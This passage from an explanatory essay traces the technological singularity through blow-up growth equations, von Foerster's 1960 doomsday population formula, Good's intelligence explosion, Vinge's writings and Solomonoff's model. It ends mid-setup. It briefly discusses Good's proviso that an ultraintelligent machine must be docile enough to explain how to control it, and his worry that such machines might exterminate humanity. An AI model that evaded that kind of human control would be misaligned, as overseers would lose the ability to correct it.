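# The technological singularity: Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay and growth models that reach infinity in a finite time

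## How a growth equation can reach infinity in a finite time

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, followed by changes too large for people to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to make such minds possible within thirty years. He described "the Singularity" as "a point where our models must be discarded".

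The word "singularity" is much older in mathematics, where one of its meanings is the time at which the solution of an equation becomes infinite, also called a blow-up. Some of the equations that demographers, economists and AI researchers use to describe growth have solutions that blow up. Most equations for fast growth do not, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

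A quantity grows exponentially when it gains in proportion to its size. If x is the quantity and t is time, then

dx/dt = kx

where dx/dt is the gain per unit of time and k is the growth rate. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), with x₀ the starting value. At a growth rate of 5% a year, x doubles every 13.9 years, whether it stands at one or at one billion. It will pass any number if one waits long enough, but on every date it is finite.

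Now let the growth rate itself go up as x goes up. The simplest way to write this is to raise x to a power r:

dx/dt = kx^r

The growth rate is then kx^(r−1). If r = 1, growth is again exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that x grows with the square of time when r = ½. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and x reaches infinity in a finite time.

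To see why, collect the x terms on one side and integrate from the start to time t:

x₀^(1−r) − x^(1−r) = (r − 1)kt

Because r is above 1, x^(1−r) is one divided by a positive power of x, so it shrinks towards zero as x grows. The left side can therefore never exceed x₀^(1−r). The right side climbs steadily with time, and it arrives at that limit on the date

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) · k · x₀^(r−1))

As t approaches t*, x passes every finite number. The growth curve does not continue beyond that date.

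If k = 5% a year, r = 2 and x₀ = 1, the solution is x = 20/(20 − t), which reaches infinity at year 20.

| x | Year reached | Time for the last doubling | Growth rate at that point | Exponential growth at 5%, same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 5% a year | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 years | 10% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 years | 20% | 2.12 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 2.5 years | 40% | 2.40 |
| 16 | 18.75 | 1.25 years | 80% | 2.55 |
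| 1,024 | 19.98 | about a week | 5,120% | 2.72 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, the sum of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on. The arithmetic is the same as in Zeno's paradox of the runner who must pass infinitely many halfway points. As Baez (2016) recalls in *Struggles with the Continuum*, mathematicians answer the paradox by showing that infinitely many terms can have a finite sum. The exponential, which started at the same 5%, has grown only 2.7-fold by year 20.

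Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that x reaches infinity in a finite time if its growth rate rises with any positive power of x, however small. Any exponent r above 1 is therefore enough. With r = 1.1 and the other numbers unchanged, each doubling takes 6.7% less time than the last, and the blow-up moves to year 200. After 20 years x has grown 2.87-fold, against 2.72-fold for the exponential. Someone with twenty years of slightly noisy data could not tell these two curves apart, though only the first reaches infinity in a finite time. By year 100 the difference is clear, with growth of 1,024-fold against 148-fold.

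A low exponent also spreads the growth out. Nine-tenths of the way to its blow-up, the curve with r = 1.1 has already risen ten-billion-fold. The curve with r = 2 has risen only tenfold by then, and the curve with r = 3 only 3.2-fold, so nearly all the growth happens at the very end.

The blow-up date also depends on the starting point. If x starts at 2 instead of 1 in the r = 2 example, the date moves from year 20 to year 10. Johansen and Sornette call this type of singularity "movable", a term from mathematics. The equation contains no date, so predicting one requires estimating x₀, k and r. Errors in those estimates change the predicted date. With a k of 4%, for example, it moves from year 20 to year 25.

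### A test for any growth law

A power of x is only one way for a growth rate to rise. Write the general case as dx/dt = f(x), where f is any positive function of x. Ord derives the condition for a blow-up by adding up waiting times. When x is growing by f(x) per year, a small gain dx takes dx/f(x) years. The time for the whole climb from x₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small waits:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

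If this integral is finite, x reaches infinity in a finite time equal to the integral. If the integral is infinite, x stays finite for ever. W. F. Osgood established this test in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014). *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states that the condition is necessary and sufficient, as long as f is reasonably smooth and stays positive as x grows.

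For exponential growth the integral is infinite, because each doubling takes 13.9 years and reaching infinity requires infinitely many doublings. For f(x) = 0.05x² the integral is exactly 20 years.

A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to produce a blow-up. Ord gives the example of something that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year and more than three-trillion-fold by the end of the second, but it would still be finite at every date. A blow-up requires the growth rate itself to pass every bound before a fixed date, and here it rises by only ten percentage points a month.

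*Numerical integration of blow-up problems* (2017) gives two conditions for blow-up that apply to growth laws without erratic dips. A blow-up is possible only if the growth rate, f(x)/x, increases without limit as x does. It is certain if f grows at least as fast as x raised to some power greater than 1. In the narrow range between these conditions, some growth laws, such as f(x) = x log x, have solutions that grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

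The test depends on f at every value of x up to infinity, and nobody has data for that. Suppose the r = 2 equation holds until x reaches 1,000, and the growth rate then stays at the 5,000% a year it has reached. Every value up to year 19.98 is the same as before, but growth is exponential from then on, so there is no blow-up. Past growth alone therefore cannot establish that a blow-up lies ahead. Any argument for one also depends on an assumption about the form of f beyond the data.

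Osgood's test also assumes that growth depends only on the present value of x. Ichida studies equations in which growth depends on past values too, and proves that this dependence can cause a blow-up that would not otherwise occur. But delay can also prevent a blow-up. Ord shows that a feedback loop cannot blow up if every round takes at least some fixed amount of time.

### "Singularity" in mathematics and physics

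In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function, or some other object, stops being well behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. A blow-up is a singularity in time, but a singularity in time need not involve an infinite quantity. Ichida mentions the equation dx/dt = 1/(1 − x). If x starts at 0, it reaches 1 after half a unit of time, when its value is still finite but its rate of change is infinite.

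Some infinities come from the choice of measure. In the worked example, 1/x falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the twenty years. If x were the number of calculations that a dollar buys, 1/x would be the price of a calculation, and the infinity in year 20 would be a price of zero. In Ord's more realistic example from engineering, the average time between a machine's failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%, which is impressive but not paradoxical.

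Physicists faced a similar confusion about black holes, regions from which not even light can escape. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of them had an infinity at the event horizon, their boundary. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of the coordinates. A person falling through the horizon would notice nothing special, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre, however.

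That central singularity arises from a runaway process in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Baez describes a cloud of dust with no pressure to hold it up. As gravity shrinks the cloud, it becomes denser, which makes it shrink faster, and its density becomes infinite after a finite time. Pressure in real stars resists the collapse, but Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that, on quite general assumptions, a sufficiently heavy collapsing star also ends in a singularity. Physicists still have no agreed definition of a singularity, but they usually identify one by a path that ends. An object falling into the black hole has a finite time left, and the theory contains no continuation of its history after that.

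### Why an infinity usually marks the edge of a model

Physicists seldom believe in the infinities they calculate. Baez describes the mathematician Zhihong Xia's 1992 proof that, under Newton's law of gravity, five particles can fly off to infinity in a finite time. A lighter particle travels back and forth between two orbiting pairs, and each trip drives the pairs apart faster. The solution is undefined after the moment they reach infinity. This can't happen to real bodies such as planets, because it requires point particles that can come arbitrarily close together and have no speed limit.

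In most sciences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers take singular behaviour as a sign that their theory is inadequate under those conditions. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (Crowther 2025) describes a precedent that physicists like to cite, the hydrogen atom. Under the older theory of electricity, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall in, at which point the force on it becomes infinite. But atoms survive, and quantum mechanics replaced the older theory. In quantum mechanics, the electron has a lowest energy level and cannot fall in.

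The philosopher John Earman, whose view Crowther sets out, does not accept this lesson for black holes. He objects that the existence of ordinary matter refuted the collapsing atom, while no observation refutes general relativity in the same way. He would treat the singularities as predictions of the theory. In *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, Crowther and De Haro (2021) answer this objection, at least for singularities where the curvature of spacetime grows without bound. Physicists expect quantum effects to add terms to Einstein's equations. These terms are negligible where the curvature is small but dominate near the singularity, so a solution that omits them is unreliable where it becomes infinite.

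The same argument applies to growth equations. Adding a small braking term to the r = 2 example gives dx/dt = 0.05x²(1 − x/1,000). At the start, the new term lowers the growth rate by a tenth of one percent, which is too little for anyone to measure. The curve reaches 100 only about five weeks later than the original, but then levels off at 1,000. Earman's defence does little to justify keeping the infinity here. Whatever may be true at the centre of a black hole, an infinite population is impossible on a finite Earth, as Johansen and Sornette say.

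Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity of this kind to become infinite, but adds that a hyperbolic model can still be good if it fits growth over a large range better than equally simple alternatives do, even though it must fail before t*. Johansen and Sornette go further and hold that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that something missing from the equation has to take over before t*. It does not show what that is or whether anyone would experience it as an upheaval. For example, if the ceiling in the last example is 3 instead of 1,000, the growth rate never reaches 4% a year, and after about forty years x is close to 3 and has almost stopped growing.

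## The 1960 population equation and its infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a hyperbolic equation for world population that reaches infinity in late 2026. Its lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and societies regulate themselves. The equation matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates and forecast the world total fairly well for another three decades. The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

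### Growth through cooperation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food as their numbers rise, and the total levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that creatures able to communicate might escape this rule. They can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better protection from hazards and better living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with the population. The authors put this forward tentatively, and wrote it as

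a = a₀N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people, a is the growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants. The yearly increase is a times N, so dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). The exponent is above 1, which means that N becomes infinite at a finite date, t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. To find the numbers, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that came closest to them. The result was

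N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in years AD. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. With k at 0.99, the yearly increase is proportional to N^2.01, almost exactly the square of the population.

Each doubling takes about half the time remaining before t₀. The paper prints 0.445 for this fraction, but its general formula gives 0.50. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

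Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomical estimate of when the universe began. They attributed the error to the assumption about communication, which loses its meaning that far back.

### How firm was the date?

The value 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, but two decimal places are not precise enough to identify the day. Von Foerster chose the 13th because it was his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The 1960 paper gives the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, or from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

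This error shrinks over time, which gave von Foerster and colleagues some confidence. They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could predict it to within about ten.

But the stated error describes only the scatter of one set of data around one curve. *Hominid evolution* (2010) fits the same kind of curve to data up to 2000 and gets a blow-up near 2040. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gets 2030. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. A later blow-up with a higher k fits population figures up to 2000 about as well as an earlier one with a lower k. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and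 found values of k between 0.88 and 1.14.

Yakovenko also doubts that one curve describes the whole period. In newer estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, growth followed the hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. The speed of growth quadrupled around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. Before then, growth was already faster than exponential, but it followed a much slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130.

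### The dispute and the record

In March 1961 *Science* printed several letters about the paper under the title *Doomsday*, by Robertson, Bond and colleagues, with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. The demographer Ansley Coale joined the debate that June. In April 1962 von Foerster and his colleagues published a further defence, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" to mean what would follow from an assumption, and "forecast" to mean what the author expects to happen. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), critics attacked the prediction of human extinction, the lack of a model behind the curve and its "suspicious simplicity".

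The dispute came from a disagreement about what drives population. Demographers worked from birth and death rates, which they assumed would settle down, and they thought a formula without births or deaths left out the essentials. The natural scientists on the other side thought that a society's ability to communicate, and so to enlarge its own resources, also mattered.

For a long time the count favoured the formula. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later articles in *Science*: the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" of 1975, and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" of 1987. The second title was accurate. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975 and 4.7 billion for 1987, when the world held about 4.1 and 5 billion. Population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is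 it Really Coming?*

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Formula compared with actual | Growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.3 billion | 5% too low | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.2 billion | 11% too high | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 times too high | 14% |
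| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.06 billion | 5.8 times too high | 26% |

The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except for 2023, where Yakovenko uses the World Bank's.

Writers give different dates for the equation's failure. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, and Yakovenko dates the departure to after 2000. These dates are compatible because the growth rate left the curve long before the total population did.

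World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962, according to *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009). The formula gives only 1.5% for that year and does not reach 2.1% until about 1980, so the actual population at first rose above the forecast. The actual rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, but the forecast did not catch up with the actual population until the mid-1990s. So when Umpleby wrote in 1987, the forecast of the total still looked good, although the growth rate had been falling for 25 years and the equation requires it to rise.

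### Was the paper a joke?

In 2026 *Science* published Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", which revisits the journal's 1960 article. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Birchenall credits the authors for their modelling and early successes and records the eventual failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that Birchenall overlooks its irony. By Rocha's account, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. He expected limits to produce some kind of regulator, and his larger point was that the behaviour of a system that adapts cannot be predicted from past data.

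The paper's discussion section supports the first part of this. It accepts the view of the optimists of the day that technology would always feed a growing population. It predicts that later generations will have enough to eat but "will be squeezed to death". It then proposes a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat, to hold the population at a chosen level. Since nobody wants to shorten lives, this would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The section mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and adds that others have suggested space travel, though the travellers could not be allowed to return.

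In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster, a father of three, did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for birth control.

Rocha's other claims go beyond the text. Von Foerster and colleagues say that people must set up a regulator, which will be "extraordinarily difficult", not that one will emerge. They also don't warn against extrapolating from the past, and they do so themselves when they argue that food will suffice because technology has kept pace for over 100 generations and so will keep pace for at least three more. Rocha may well be right about von Foerster's wider views, but the evidence for that comes from their conversations and von Foerster's work on self-organising systems.

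The paper was ironic only about the date. The authors seriously proposed that a larger population grows at a faster rate, and they tested this hypothesis against data. It has not held since the 1960s.

Cohen makes a different complaint to Gibbs, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, though the authors hoped for smaller families. Shendruk points out that the global birth rate is now about half of what it was in 1960, which is roughly what they asked for. They were wrong about how hard it would be. Some governments did use compulsion, China's above all, but birth rates also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil, where couples chose to have smaller families.

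### Kapitza's finite version

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza kept hyperbolic growth for the past but removed the infinity. *A mathematical model for global population growth* (Kapitza, 1992) describes a "stabilized explosive instability" in which the population levels off at 15 billion. *The phenomenological theory of world population growth* (Kapitza, 1996) gives a fuller account.

If k is rounded to 1, the 1960 formula is N = C/(T₁ − t), and the yearly increase is C/(T₁ − t)². This becomes infinite at T₁ because the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Kapitza added a constant to prevent that:

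dN/dt = C / ((T₁ − t)² + τ²)

The constant τ is about one human generation. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* gives the parameters as C = 1.86 × 10¹¹, T₁ = 2007 and τ = 42 years. In 1700, when T₁ was 307 years away, the extra term changed the yearly increase by less than 2%. In 2007 it limits the increase to 105 million people a year, where it would otherwise be infinite. After that, the increase falls at the same pace as it rose.

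Adding up the yearly increases gives the population:

N = (C/τ) · arccot((T₁ − t)/τ)

The arccotangent never exceeds π, so the population approaches πC/τ, or 13.9 billion. Half of the growth occurs in the 84 years from 1965 to 2049, when the population grows from a quarter of its final size to three-quarters.

Golosovsky also gives the equation in a form that contains no date:

dN/dt = (C/τ²) · sin²(τN/C)

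When the population is small, the sine nearly equals the angle, and the right side reduces to N²/C, the old hyperbolic law. At 13.9 billion the sine is zero and growth stops. The two laws are therefore almost the same over most of history and differ only at population sizes that nobody had yet observed.

Kapitza's curve gives 5.3 billion for 1990, 6.2 billion for 2000 and 8.3 billion for 2020. The first two match the rounded counts, though 1990 had already passed when Kapitza published. The third is 5% too high, but much closer than the 1960 equation's 26.6 billion. The curve is less accurate on the growth rate, which it has peaking at 1.7% in about 1989. The actual peak was higher and came a generation earlier. Yakovenko makes a similar objection about the yearly increase in population. Kapitza expected it to peak in about 2007 and later moved the date to 2000, but by then the increase was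 already falling.

In Yakovenko's own version, the term τ² prevents the population itself from becoming infinite, instead of its yearly increase:

N = C / √((T₁ − t)² + τ²)

With T₁ = 2030 and τ = 32 years, this version matches the data from 1700 to 2023, then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. That peak already looks too low. The population was 8.06 billion in mid-2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it reached 8.23 billion around the start of 2026. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Both versions remove the infinity and follow the past closely, but one leads to a permanent population of 14 billion and the other to a steep decline, so choosing between them requires knowing why growth slowed.

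### What falling fertility did to the feedback

Golosovsky traces the hyperbola to a loop between people and the number of people that the Earth can support. People invent things that raise this number, called the carrying capacity, and do so faster the more of them there are. If each person raises it by a fixed percentage, then

dK/dt = γKN

where K now stands for the carrying capacity and γ for a person's inventiveness. Population soon fills whatever room there is, so N stays close to K and the equation becomes dN/dt = γN², which blows up. The economist Michael Kremer gave a related explanation in terms of technology and output.

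In the loop, more people produce more resources, and more resources produce more people. The second link broke during the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, as medicine and food supplies improve, and birth rates follow some decades later. The population grows unusually fast during the delay, which is why world growth was so far above the formula's prediction in 1962. Once birth rates fall, extra resources no longer lead to more people. Golosovsky suggests that before the 1960s most of the surplus went into population growth, and that afterwards more of it went into a better standard of living.

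Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built this change into a model, which Golosovsky describes. Their population equation is

dN/dt = rNS(1 − l)

where S is what a person produces beyond bare subsistence, r is a constant and l is the share of people who can read. Literacy stands in for education, since fertility tends to be lower where women are better educated. When few people can read, a larger surplus speeds up population growth. But the surplus also pays for schooling, and as l approaches 1 the growth rate goes to zero, however large the surplus becomes. The same wealth that drove the explosion thus ends it. By March 2026 two-thirds of people lived in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, about the number that keeps a population steady, according to Nater (2026), in *Experts*.

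*The HKV method of solving of replicator equations* (2012) points out that population growth slowed in the same decades when most of the world became an "information community". This is a problem for the 1960 hypothesis that communication drives growth, which implies that growth should have sped up.

The same work shows that hyperbolic growth can arise without cooperation. Suppose humanity consists of many groups, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. The fastest-growing groups make up more and more of the total, so the average growth rate rises. If the rates have a suitable spread, the total follows the hyperbolic law exactly. The close fit found in 1960 was therefore weak evidence for the coalition theory.

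In this version, population becomes infinite when the average growth rate does. That would require some groups to multiply at unlimited speed, which is biologically impossible. The highest growth rate Golosovsky knows of for any human population is 14% a year, and the rate given by the 1960 formula passed that in late 2019. Even if birth rates had never fallen, world population could have grown at most exponentially from about then on.

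Golosovsky doubts that a gradual shift between competing influences fully explains the slowdown. The growth rate rose in step with population until there were about three billion people, then turned sharply downward. Growth in the world's surplus product turned at nearly the same time. Golosovsky compares this with a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, and argues that the change others expected between 2026 and 2040 had already happened in the 1960s. His evidence for a new "phase" is suggestive at best, since it is mostly that several other trends, including European integration, also changed pace in those years.

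The model with literacy does not reproduce the turn in the surplus. Its surplus grows at the rate γN, so it keeps growing after the population levels off, but only exponentially.

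## From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's first article, 1958 to 1985

The population equation of 1960 includes only people. Around the same time, the mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" for a coming break in human history, and another mathematician, I. J. Good, argued that machines could cause an explosion by designing better machines. Vinge brought the word and the idea together in the early 1980s.

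### An "essential singularity" in history

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long tribute for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, he recalls a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". This acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

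Ulam describes his conversation with von Neumann in one sentence and does not date it. He summarises instead of quoting, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In a 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam said he had written the first draft "in haste". The letter is now in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study.

In this account, technology and the way people live were both accelerating. Superhuman minds are not part of it. In his last years, von Neumann was working on a theory of automata and had become interested in the nervous system. Ulam describes this work a few pages later but does not connect it with the remark.

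If von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense, he was describing something other than growth to infinity. For complex numbers, the function 1/z grows without limit as z approaches zero, whereas e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. In any region around zero, however small, e^(1/z) takes every value except zero infinitely many times, so knowing roughly where z is gives almost no information about the function's value. That would be a good image for a future that nobody can predict, but a single phrase in a friend's paraphrase is too little to show that von Neumann intended it.

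Ulam compares von Neumann's own forecasts to "analytic continuation", a mathematical method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not.

### Good's intelligence explosion

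The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people had built a machine good enough to design a better one. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He considered it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

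The famous version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good that the blog flyingpenguin quotes in *Good 1964*. The argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
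2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

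The first step is a definition, so it does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The third step assumes that the machine would be a far better designer than the people who built it, and so could improve on their work. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, and a large team would probably build it over many years. A machine could be better than every individual designer and still be unable to match the team, at least until its owners could afford to run many copies.

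The fourth step requires the process to repeat, which Good leaves implicit, as Ord points out. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, so it should be able to produce a better successor. But this doesn't establish how much better each successor will be or how long each round will take. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the machines keep improving for ever but never become 22% better than the first. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that Good developed no explicit model of a blow-up. Good's "explosion" is a feedback loop, and whether it reaches infinity, grows exponentially or dies out depends on quantities he did not specify.

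The proviso applies only to the fifth step. Docility affects whether people can rely on machines for all later inventions, but not whether the explosion occurs. The proviso also leaves people in an awkward position, because they would depend on the machine to explain how to control it, and the machine would have to be cooperative before they had that explanation.

Many writers quote the passage without its proviso, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, ends the quotation at "need ever make", and so does Kendiukhov. The omission makes Good sound more confident about the outcome than he was. He did want the machine built, however, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

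Good devoted much of the paper to the brain because he thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of human thought. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells might work together. He did not try to describe the later machines, which other machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later made a broader version of this claim, about history as a whole.

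### The story that Vinge could not write

Good found it curious that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge, later a mathematics professor at San Diego State University, was a high-school senior in 1962, the year of Good's first talk. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls wanting to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He called this intelligence amplification, as opposed to artificial intelligence.

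In the plot, scientists would test the link on chimpanzees before trying it on the hero. Vinge's younger sister said that it all sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee first and saved the human for a sequel. The story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, according to Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*

Its hero is Norman, a chimpanzee whose brain works with a powerful computer. Someone has forgotten to disconnect the computer from the United States government's central files, so Norman absorbs everything in them, including military secrets. He escapes from the most secure base in the country, eludes an army and discovers a spy ring that his keepers had missed. His keepers catch him largely by luck, after he goes out of range of his computer.

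The general in charge then wants to ban the technique. He argues that people cannot outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are, so if they amplified the wrong person they could lose everything. But when he learns that the Soviet Union has linked a dog to a computer, and that one of its leaders plans to be next, he decides that his own side has to get there first. He also sees that this invention differs from all earlier ones because it provides "an increased capability for invention". This is close to the second step of Good's argument, with an amplified animal in place of a machine.

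Vinge never wrote the sequel. When he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot convincingly portray a mind much better than their own. Vinge lists some ways around this, such as keeping superhuman characters offstage, showing them as children, or disguising them.

None of these tricks solves a second problem, the setting. Superhuman minds would transform the world, and the author has to describe that world even if the minds never appear in the story. Vinge observes that a bright person like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. Science-fiction writers who want realistic futures extrapolate from known technology, as Twain could have. If technology soon produces minds as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, this method fails at that date,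 and writers can only guess at what comes later.

This account comes from the 2001 collection, so it describes the lesson of the 1966 story with hindsight and in terms Vinge did not have in 1966. He also credits others, including Good, with spreading the ideas that were current in his youth.

### The panel of 1982 and the article of 1983

Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The evidence for this date is his own memory, nearly twenty years later. It occurred to him on the panel that things would become very different soon after anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence. People would no longer supply the creative impetus, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*.

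Vinge first published the idea in a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and people would no longer understand the world around them. He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war to hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible. He returned to the subject in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

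Vinge's comparison is with the failure of general relativity at the centre of a black hole, not with the infinite density there. The passage contains no growth curve and no quantity that goes to infinity.

Vinge told *Locus* that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own. Both men expected a future that people could not foresee, but von Neumann attributed it to the advance of technology in general, and Vinge to the creation of something smarter than human. Kendiukhov observes that if the singularity means the moment when machines overtake people, the growth before it could be linear or even slower. Technology could also transform life at a rising pace without producing any superhuman mind. Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and lists Good under "intelligence explosion" and Vinge under "prediction horizon". The ninth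 is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, consider plausible.

Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in *Omni* in January 1983, though many writers say he coined the term in 1993. Sandberg credits it to the essay of that year, and History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the *Omni* article to January 1993. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the 1983 article "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Socrates (2012) reproduces a scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. Readers of science fiction had known the term for years before the 1993 essay made it popular. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a story from the April 1989 issue of *Analog* in which a character asks "Have you ever heard of Singularity?" and names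 Vinge as the source.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Two years after the *Omni* article, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff put Good's feedback loop into equations. He had trained as a physicist and was known for a mathematical theory of learning from data. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) appears to be the first publication with an explicit model in which AI makes growth reach infinity in a finite time.

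Ord gives a simplified version of the model. Suppose that researchers double computing speed every two years, and that machines then take over their work. The first doubling still takes two years. The machine researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

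Solomonoff's own version starts from a doubling time of four years and includes human researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on machine scientists. Then

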